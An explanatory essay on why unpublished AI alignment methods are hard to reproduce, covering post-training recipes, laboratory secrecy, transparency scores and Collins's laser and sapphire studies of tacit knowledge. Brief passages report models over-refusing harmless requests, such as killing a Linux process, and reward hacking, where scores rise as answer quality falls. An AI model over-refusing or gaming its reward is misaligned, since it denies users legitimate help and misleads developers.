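# Secrecy and tacit knowledge in unpublished alignment methods

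## Why outsiders cannot reproduce an unpublished alignment method

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model behave as its developers intend. Most current methods apply to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. At that point it can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model at this stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by unrelated scraps of web text. Developers apply most alignment methods in the next stage, post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a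 certain tone and declines some requests.

AI laboratories publish much more about how their finished models behave than about how they got them to behave that way. Even developers who let anyone download a model usually release only its weights, the numbers that training produced, without the data, code or recipe. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report of a Swiss public project that releases all three. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) documented a complete post-training recipe in *Rufus-Air* because the details a team would need are "the least disclosed" in most reports.

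An outside team may carefully follow everything a laboratory has published about a method and still end up with a worse model. The laboratory may have withheld details for commercial or safety reasons, or part of the method may be skill or judgement that its holders could not write down. These two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, but a rule forcing the laboratory to disclose its secrets would not give outsiders the skill.

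### Two common methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that developers have trained on examples of questions and good answers. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

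When developers train on written principles, an AI model does much of the comparing. In the best-known version, which Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and developers train on the rewritten answers. A model also uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and its choices replace human preferences in RLHF. One of the original principles is to choose the less harmful response. Another adds a warning against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The method is appealing partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from an AI model less than a cent.

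### What a recipe contains

The whole procedure, which practitioners call a recipe, begins with a written specification of the behaviour they want. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in January 2026, called a constitution, and lets anyone reuse it. Xu and colleagues released a charter that serves the same purpose for their models. But a specification is only part of the method. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. The announcement gives no quantities, settings or order of stages. Someone also has to turn the document into training data, and *SpecAlign* (2026), which proposes automating that step, calls the manual version "slow, brittle, and expensive".

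An outsider would also need the example data, which consists of questions with good answers and questions for the model to practise on. Chang and colleagues trained on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, but how they filtered the data matters more than that total. For several stages, they removed questions that the model already got right more than 80 per cent of the time, because it had little left to learn from them. From one set of conversations, they also removed some of the cases in which the right response was to decline, so that the model would not learn to refuse too much. They state the 80 per cent threshold, but their description of the cut in refusals does not include its size, even though the recipe is meant to be open.

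During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers. The grader may be a reward model, a fixed rule or another language model. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert describes how its scores commonly keep rising after the quality of the answers has peaked and begun to decline. A grader can also work well on some questions and badly on others. For their last stage, Chang and colleagues tried a publicly available reward model with different public sets of questions. One set, unfiltered, damaged the model's coding and its ability to follow instructions. A more varied set was too hard for the reward model to score consistently, and the model's scientific reasoning got worse. They went back to the first set and filtered it. An outsider who knew only which reward model they used would have had to rediscover which questions worked with it.

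The optimisation algorithm makes the actual adjustments, and it comes with settings. In RLHF, developers usually charge the model for straying from where it started. In Lambert's notation the reward becomes

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\lambda$ is the price of drift. With a low $\lambda$ the model is freer to exploit flaws in the reward model. A high one curbs this but can slow the training down. Anyone can print the formula without printing $\lambda$.

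The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, matters as much. In trial runs for their first stage, Chang and colleagues found that training was unstable at peak rates of 0.0003 and 0.0005 but stable at 0.0001 and below. Published settings also don't always carry over to another team's model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a single framework to rerun popular techniques for training models to reason, on which published papers give contradictory advice. They found that most of the techniques depend heavily on the model, the data, the reward and the other settings.

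During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them. Xu and colleagues, for instance, test for over-refusal and spot-check answers qualitatively. Some of this checking relies on experience. Lambert advises developers to evaluate many models on the same tests until they know intuitively which scores rarely change. If one of those scores falls by 10 or 20 points, something in the set-up is probably broken.

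Finally, developers must decide when to stop or restart training. The first stage of the Amazon recipe ran for 7,112 steps, but Chang and colleagues carried forward the checkpoint from step 3,799 because the test scores had levelled off long before the end. They do not explain why they chose it over nearby checkpoints with similar scores, and the choice may have made no difference. In a later stage, they noticed that between 11 and 28 per cent of the model's answers were reaching the length limit, so they stopped at step 23, doubled the limit and resumed. Nobody could have planned that change in advance, though it was easy to record afterwards. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full controlled comparisons.

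### Why a copy fails

Reproduction means that another team obtains the same result by the same method. A slightly lower score may not mean that the attempt failed, because scores vary between runs of the same test. When Chang and colleagues repeated one mathematics test on the same checkpoint under the same conditions, the scores differed by 4.6 points. A team that reaches the same score by a different method has matched the result but has not reproduced the method.

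When a real shortfall remains, the laboratory may have withheld something. Withheld knowledge is knowledge the holder could write down but chooses not to disclose, such as a dataset, a threshold or the wording of a grader's instructions.

Outsiders may also lack omitted knowledge, which the laboratory could write down and would disclose but left out because of space, effort or habit. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of training models to judge whether they have enough evidence, is unusually frank about such gaps. It reconstructs its training record from old scripts and logs, and marks unrecoverable settings as not recorded. The record also lacks the full history of how the data was generated and most of the random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone was keeping these details secret.

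Knowledge is strictly tacit if a willing holder cannot put it into words or files that would let a competent stranger succeed. An observer cannot tell from an unwilling holder's silence whether the knowledge could be put into words, and a beginner might fail even with good instructions. Lambert's intuition for broken training runs may be strictly tacit, but this is doubtful because Lambert wrote part of it down as a rule about 10 or 20 points. Sociologists of science, especially Harry Collins, have classified such cases in more detail.

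A team can also fail because it lacks resources. The first stage of the Amazon recipe alone used 512 specialised processors for about 13 days. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. Developing Tülu 3, a well-known open recipe, took something like thousands of experiments and evaluations. Data rights are another obstacle. NVIDIA (2025) promised to release all the Nemotron 3 training data for which it holds redistribution rights, which is most but not all of it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used chat transcripts whose licence forbids redistribution, so it instead provided instructions for rebuilding the test set, along with hashes, digital fingerprints that let another team check its copy.

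Finally, the original result may have been unsound. Lambert recalls a run of papers around 2023 and 2024 in which small models appeared to beat GPT-4, then the leading model, on automatic chat tests. The models did not perform as well in general use, and few people adopted them. Luck can also inflate a result, though by less. Lambert recommends training with several random seeds and keeping the strongest model, which is sensible engineering, but an outsider who trains only once should not expect to match the best of several runs.

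An outsider may fail to reproduce a method because they lack computers or data rights, or because the original result was unsound. These are not problems of knowledge, since an outsider who lacks 512 processors knows what is missing, and no disclosure or apprenticeship will reproduce an effect that never existed. Anyone investigating a failed copy has to rule these causes out before attributing the failure to knowledge that someone withheld, omitted or could not express.

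### An invented example

Suppose a team wants its model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Lambert reproduces a real exchange in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and the model declined on the ground that it would be wrong to harm processes "or any other living being".

The invented team collects 40,000 requests and has an automated grader label each one as dangerous or harmless, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It trains the model to refuse the dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones. The team reports that the finished model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests and only 3 per cent of harmless ones. An outside team with enough computers follows the report, using the same 40,000 requests. Its model refuses 96 per cent of dangerous requests, nearly matching the original, but it also refuses 19 per cent of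 harmless ones, which is too many.

The report is missing both withheld and omitted details. The team discarded every request on which the grader's confidence fell below 0.87. It withheld that number because someone who knew which borderline requests the model had never seen would know where to attack it. The team also trained with five random seeds and kept the best model, but omitted this from the report because it always does this and nobody thought to mention it.

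The remaining item could be tacit knowledge or only an omission. One researcher on the team read a hundred refusals every evening and twice had the run stopped and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, although the measured rates were good, because the refusals "looked wrong" to her. When her colleagues asked what she saw, she said that the model was reacting to single words rather than to the request, and that some of the apologies were too long. They wrote this down. A competent outsider with these notes might still stop the run on the wrong evening, or never, in which case her sense of what looks wrong may be strictly tacit. But it would only be an omission if she could explain it by trying harder, or if a file of a thousand refusals with her verdicts would teach an outsider to see the same thing.

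The outside team sees none of this. It has only one bad result, 19 per cent, and any of the three gaps could account for all or part of it.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to match a result by the Chinese company DeepSeek in training for mathematical reasoning, a field close to alignment that uses many of the same methods. The team first scored 30 points on a competition test where DeepSeek had reached 47. After much diagnosis, they added techniques of their own and reached 50. The abstract calls the missing details "concealed" and says earlier works "withhold" them, while the introduction suggests that critical details "may have been omitted". The first two words imply intent, but details can also be omitted by accident. The score of 50 doesn't show which happened, because DeepSeek may have reached 47 in a different way. A competent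 outside team that follows a published alignment method and fails may have the same difficulty finding out why.

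## Details that laboratories withhold for commercial or safety reasons

A laboratory withholds a detail when it could share it but decides not to. That decision can be a general rule rather than a separate choice about each detail. If a company has a rule against publishing training data, an engineer who follows it without thinking is still withholding the data on the company's behalf. A detail is only omitted, not withheld, if there is no such rule and the engineer would have sent it to anyone who asked.

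A company can show a detail to an auditor while withholding it from the public, or withhold it from everyone until a later date. The party withholding a detail is whoever has the right to decide whether to disclose it. A former researcher may be willing to explain a method, but if a contract forbids them to discuss it, the laboratory is the one withholding it.

### Forms of withholding

Sometimes a company publishes no technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released none for Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025. Anyone could still download the model's weights.

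More often a company names its method and leaves out the settings and data. The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which states that the model was fine-tuned with RLHF but gives no further details of the architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. The report cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without explaining which reason applies to which item. The model's size, for example, would tell a rival something, but it is harder to see how publishing it would endanger the public. The report does include results. In a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor 70.2 per cent of the time. But readers learned almost nothing about how to repeat the training. Harry Collins had found similar partial disclosure among scientists in the 1970s.

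A laboratory can also delay publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on new publication rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former research scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind refused to publish some papers at all. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition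 may not explain the whole policy, since a laboratory that only wanted to beat OpenAI would have had reason to publish that work.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that commercial pressure stops companies from sharing some research as openly as before. He said this was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable".

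Other restrictions apply to people. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes how DeepMind has made some departing staff wait before joining a rival, in some senior cases for a full year on pay. A rule like this keeps from the rival both secrets and any skills that the researcher could never have written down.

Confidentiality agreements can also restrict criticism. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from DeepMind, posted a clause from an agreement signed in 2024 and said that it "forbids any criticism forever". Although the clause covers criticism rather than technical details, a former employee could hardly explain that a published alignment method works badly without criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google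 has since told staff it will not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a whistleblower from making a protected disclosure. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared that it would still silence colleagues. Silence from former staff is therefore poor evidence that they have nothing to disclose.

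Finally, a company may disclose details to a regulator or chosen outsiders but not to the public. The non-profit Partnership on AI criticises this trend in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, observing that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure. OpenAI planned to give more technical details of GPT-4 to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Some disclosure laws do require publication, and OpenAI released its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the European Union's AI Act. The summary covers the types and quantities of data, but a team trying to copy an alignment method would need much more.

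### What companies disclose about alignment training

Outsiders usually learn about a new model mainly from its system card, a long document about the developer's tests and safeguards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had largely addressed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and was working on a training fix for later models.

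OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A rival can learn from this which parts of training to examine, but would also need the data mixture and the grader's instructions to copy the improvement.

OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company clarified which tests it had built after training and added that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. The quick correction makes oversight a more likely explanation than secrecy for the gaps in the first version.

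Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

The best evidence for comparing companies comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Eight companies listed the safeguards they add in post-training, and five of those matched the safeguards to particular risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and no company released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those tests. Seven companies said which abilities they had specifically trained for in post-training, but only IBM released code for training its model.

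The percentages below are the share of indicators that each company met in three areas.

| Company | How the model should behave | Safeguards added in post-training | How the company acquired its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 | 80 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 75 | 80 | 8 |
| Google | 75 | 40 | 33 |
| Meta | 75 | 0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek | 75 | 20 | 17 |
| IBM | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Average of all 13 | 67 | 37 | 31 |

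The last column covers all training data, including the instructions that companies give to people who write examples. Most companies are fairly open about the behaviour they want but much less open about the material they use to produce it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all of this and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million in total, so it probably had less to lose from disclosure than a company training the most capable models.

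Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is because Wan and colleagues made the test harder, and 55 of the 100 indicators were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to about 30 per cent.

However, a low score can reflect omission rather than withholding. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Others supplied at least some of the missing information when asked. After the researchers sent out provisional scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

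### Hard cases

A laboratory may withhold a detail because it would help people defeat a safeguard, as the invented team did with its confidence threshold. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and those users could avoid being flagged if the company published its exact criteria. Keeping such a detail back may be plainly right, but it still counts as withholding. This reason does not apply to everything about a safeguard. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

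A company's claim that a detail is hazardous is harder to judge when the detail would also help its rivals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made the model less useful for requests about building frontier AI systems, such as designing the pipelines for initial training. According to a statement quoted by a commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* page, Anthropic was concerned that recent models can speed up their own development, but it also noted that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model at first gave these weakened answers without notifying the user, and that Anthropic later modified the limitation. The policy was public, but users could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. Anthropic chose to withhold that information, whether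 mainly for safety or for competitive reasons.

One team in a company may hide a filtering threshold from the team that writes the technical report. In that case the first team is withholding the number, and the public does not learn it because the writers do not have it. An interviewer who spoke only to the writers would get an honest "we don't know" and might wrongly conclude that the method relies on knowledge nobody can put into words. Classifying the detail correctly requires finding out who knows it.

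In each of these cases, the laboratory could disclose the detail immediately if the right person changed their mind. This is true whether the motive for withholding it is public safety, profit or embarrassment, so motive plays no part in the classification. Outsiders could not classify details by motive anyway, because they cannot observe motives and companies often have several at once.

A company's motive for withholding a detail matters when judging the decision. If the company withholds a threshold because attackers could use it, it has no obvious reason to refuse a trustworthy auditor access, and it should be able to explain what harm disclosure would cause. If it only wants to protect its lead, the reason for secrecy weakens as rivals catch up, and people may fairly ask what the public gets in return.

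### Whether safety justifies the secrecy

Apart from attacks on safeguards, the main safety argument for withholding is that open research speeds up a dangerous race. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises DeepMind for apparently avoiding hype about its progress. It advises against working on more capable AI at all, but argues that anyone who insists on doing so should choose a laboratory that can keep its research private, to avoid feeding an arms race that could kill everyone. Hassabis made a milder version of this argument when he told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing" because so much needs sorting out before AI reaches human-level generality.

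This argument works only if secrecy slows rivals down. People at the leading laboratories mostly told Albergotti that it does not, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees, and DeepMind would have little reason to pay departing staff to stay at home for a year if their leaving made no difference. But if the staff are even partly right, secrecy mostly shuts out universities and independent safety researchers, who cannot hire people away from the laboratories.

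The essay is also about making AI more capable. For alignment methods, a good reply is that everyone benefits when a rival adopts them. The public has to live with every company's models, including the least careful company's, and outside researchers can find faults in a published method that its inventors missed. Anthropic accepts some of this reasoning in practice, since it lets anyone reuse its constitution.

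Alignment methods also make better products. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI credited post-training with improving the model's factual accuracy and adherence to desired behaviour, and customers will pay for both. A careless company that copied the method might earn more and spend the money on a more powerful model. However, OpenAI also found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after RLHF, so RLHF added little raw ability in that case. That 2023 finding may not hold for current training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, as ByteDance and Tsinghua did in *DAPO*, and a better way of grading answers could help with either alignment or reasoning.

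The safety argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for the few details that would directly help an attacker, such as a threshold or the signs that get a user flagged. It is much weaker for the rest of an alignment method, such as how a team balanced refusals against helpfulness. A company that published this would mostly give up a commercial advantage, and other developers could use it to make their own models safer.

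## Collins's laser and sapphire studies

A laboratory might be unable to disclose a whole method even if it wanted to. The classic argument for this comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", which he later rephrased as the slogan that we can know more than we can tell. His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation and still ride without falling.

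Polanyi thought this happens because of where people direct their attention. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on dozens of small muscular movements. Attending to those movements makes the riding worse, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. He held that a lesson only works if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they have practised applying it at the bedside.

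Polanyi accepted that someone else might work out what the cyclist is doing, and he gave a formula for it. A rider tilting at an angle $\alpha$ while moving at speed $v$ must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$. Nobody can ride a bicycle by following this formula, although Harry Collins, quoted in Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. A written explanation can therefore be correct and still not help a human learner.

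Polanyi drew mostly on everyday examples and psychological experiments, whereas Collins went into laboratories and asked how scientists had learned to do something difficult. He found that some people kept secrets and others were unaware of some of what they knew, often in the same laboratory.

### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. But at higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, and the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory had this transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser working early in 1968, but the design stayed classified for two years.

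The laser was not expensive or large. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A laboratory that failed to copy it was probably not short of resources.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers in the summer of 1971. He asked each one for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, usually with a tour of the laboratory, and later members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

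Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging people with it. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period, such as for a fellowship or student placement.

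Scientists often visited another laboratory, built a laser that failed, and then went back or telephoned with more questions. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser.

### Secrecy and ignorance together

Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full scientific articles but leave out information.

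Scientists also withheld information in person. No laboratory refused a visit outright, and nearly all told Collins that anyone could look around, but some showed visitors only part of the equipment. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which works well because visitors don't know which questions matter. Scientists admitted this to Collins only when he asked detailed technical questions.

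The main motive for secrecy was competition between universities. Small laboratories worried that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment, which was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them.

Ignorance also caused trouble. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. A Canadian scientist noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current). Builders at the time thought inductance hardly mattered, and the scientist noticed its role only because of previous experience.

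For one design of laser electrode, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The source laboratory didn't know that rough electrodes would work, so it could not have disclosed this. Because the British universities were competing, they did not share what they had learned, and the ignorance lasted longer. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

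Secrecy cannot explain why Bob Harrison, who had already built one TEA laser, had enormous difficulty building a second. His own working laser was on the other side of the laboratory at the time, according to the summary of a 1975 paper by Collins and Harrison in Cardiff University's *Publications*.

Collins explained many of the failures in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

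This knowledge was unrecognised rather than strictly tacit, since anyone can write down "keep this lead short". Practitioners kept the lead short without knowing that this mattered to the result. Thornton objects that it was not even knowledge, because the builders were copying a shape and were unaware of the lead's length. This is a reasonable point about the word, but either way, a laboratory with nothing to hide would still have left the detail out.

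It is harder to say how far secrecy explains why the written sources failed. Collins was certain that scientists wrote at least the early articles to establish who had been first, so they were a poor test of what writing can do. A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Unfortunately, Collins published before he knew the result, which would have tested whether a very thorough description was enough.

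### The sapphire measurements

Collins's second study concerned a measurement that only one Russian group could make. He described it in a working paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), and published the final version in 2001.

The quality factor of a material, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. If an object vibrates $f$ times a second, its vibration falls to half its original size after a time

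$$t_{1/2} = \frac{Q \ln 2}{\pi f}$$

Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors, to reduce noise in the signal. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about $5 \times 10^7$, although groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland had tried. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the vibration would take roughly 37 minutes to halve at the Moscow value and less than five at the best value measured elsewhere.

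Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, and the Russians let people think their sapphire might have been developed for military use. The claim broke no law of physics, though, and mistakes in this experiment tend to make Q look too low. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air and sets the crystal ringing. Energy can leak through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but it is hard to add energy by accident.

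In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never got a Q above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

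The Glasgow group kept trying because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of very long days they measured a Q of over $10^8$. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

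The visits had changed how the Glasgow group worked in several ways. The group had been hanging crystals on steel piano wire, and Checkhov gave them a very fine Chinese silk thread. The Russians had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower values. Fine tungsten wire was better still, but it needed exactly the right amount of polishing and made the clamp more critical. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, without cutting it, and Checkhov's way of working showed how many tiny adjustments this might take.

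The thread also needed grease. This was hardly a secret, since the Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book published in English in 1985, but no one could say how much to use. One method was to grease a thicker thread with lard, wipe it, hang the crystal in it to leave a thin track, and then hang the crystal on the fine thread in the same place. Checkhov also greased the fine thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried this, found that only some people had suitable skin, and wrote in its notebook about switching from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

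The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they were tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. He also saved time by pumping out air for half as long as the Glasgow group, which had spent about two and a half hours on this before every measurement. He kept the best vacuum for the final runs.

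### Five kinds of knowledge

Collins defined tacit knowledge broadly in this study, as whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or have not, put into words, diagrams or instructions. He divided it into five kinds.

| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | Example from the sapphire study |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder does not want to tell, or a journal has no space for it | Using a poorer vacuum for trial runs |
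| Mismatched salience | The holder does not know what needs saying, and the learner does not know what to ask | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, so the learner has to see or feel it | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something without realising that it matters | Some aspects of the choice of thread and the clamping |
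| Uncognized or uncognizable | People have an ability without knowing how they do it, such as speaking their native language | None |

Collins calls concealed knowledge "not very interesting" as a philosophical category, since only logistics or a deliberate choice keeps it from the learner. His definition covers withheld and omitted knowledge. The vacuum was probably an omission, because scientists rarely report the vacuum they used in trial runs and nothing suggests that the Russians were hiding it. The category may still be the most useful one for a government deciding whether to require disclosure, because a written answer could supply what is missing.

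The short thread shows how published knowledge can still fail to reach people. A short thread is less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used longer ones, similar to those planned for full-size detectors. The Russians' book included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but as Collins points out, a reader could easily take it for a schematic picture. The Russians had no reason to explain that the drawing was literal unless they knew that readers would misunderstand it.

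Ostensive knowledge is closer to what Polanyi had in mind. During a run that Collins watched, an experimenter in the Glasgow group looked at the band of grease on the crystal and judged that there was slightly too little. The Q did come out a little low. The experimenter could explain that too much grease lets the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick and slip, but a beginner could not learn from this explanation what the right amount looks like.

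Collins found no uncognizable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow. Both groups had trained as physicists and shared what he calls the same broad language of science. He expects such knowledge to become visible only when people with very different scientific outlooks meet. Philosophers disagree about whether science will explain it, but Collins argues that the answer makes little difference to someone trying to repeat an experiment now.

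These categories can change over time. As scientists understand an experiment better, they recognise things they had been doing without realising it and can write them down. Manufacturers may also build the skill into a device that anyone can switch on. Collins later replaced the five kinds with a three-part classification.

### Reporting the number of attempts

Someone who fails to repeat a result has to decide whether to keep trying. Giving up too early wastes the effort already spent and may cast doubt on a sound result, but carrying on could waste years on a false one. One physicist told Collins that the helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did.

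Collins proposed that papers report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs, each lasting around a day, to succeed for the first time. It now needs about seven two-hour runs for each new sample, with a range of 1 to 13. He calls information like this a "second order measure of skill", because it indicates how difficult the skill is without explaining how to perform it.

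The idea came from earlier work by Collins with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone, which Cardiff University summarises. They watched a veterinary surgeon search for a ferret's uterus, fail to find it after six tries and close the wound. The surgeon could not give rules for the search, but could tell a novice to try about half a dozen times before giving up.

Collins's proposal would take little effort to follow, and it would have helped the Glasgow group, who did not know that days of unchanged results were normal. It would also help with alignment methods, where developers may run many unsuccessful experiments before the one they publish. Lambert's estimate for Tülu 3 is a rough version of what Collins wants. The main obstacle is that scientists usually write as if their work had been easy, and Collins concedes that admitting difficulty would look like weakness. A count of runs also doesn't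 show whether a result was hard to get because of secrecy or because of the skill required. A result may need 165 runs because the method takes great skill, or because a rival withheld the one setting that would have made it work on the second run.

### Limits of the two studies

Both studies are small. One follows a single type of laser, and the other a single measurement, mainly between two groups. Collins acknowledged that the laser was an unusually suitable case. It was new, so few of the builders had learned the necessary skills as students, and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. In an interview with Marcelo Fetz, published as *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he said he had been lucky to get such a clean result. Older techniques may depend just as much on tacit knowledge, but nobody would notice it because most people in the field would already have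 it.

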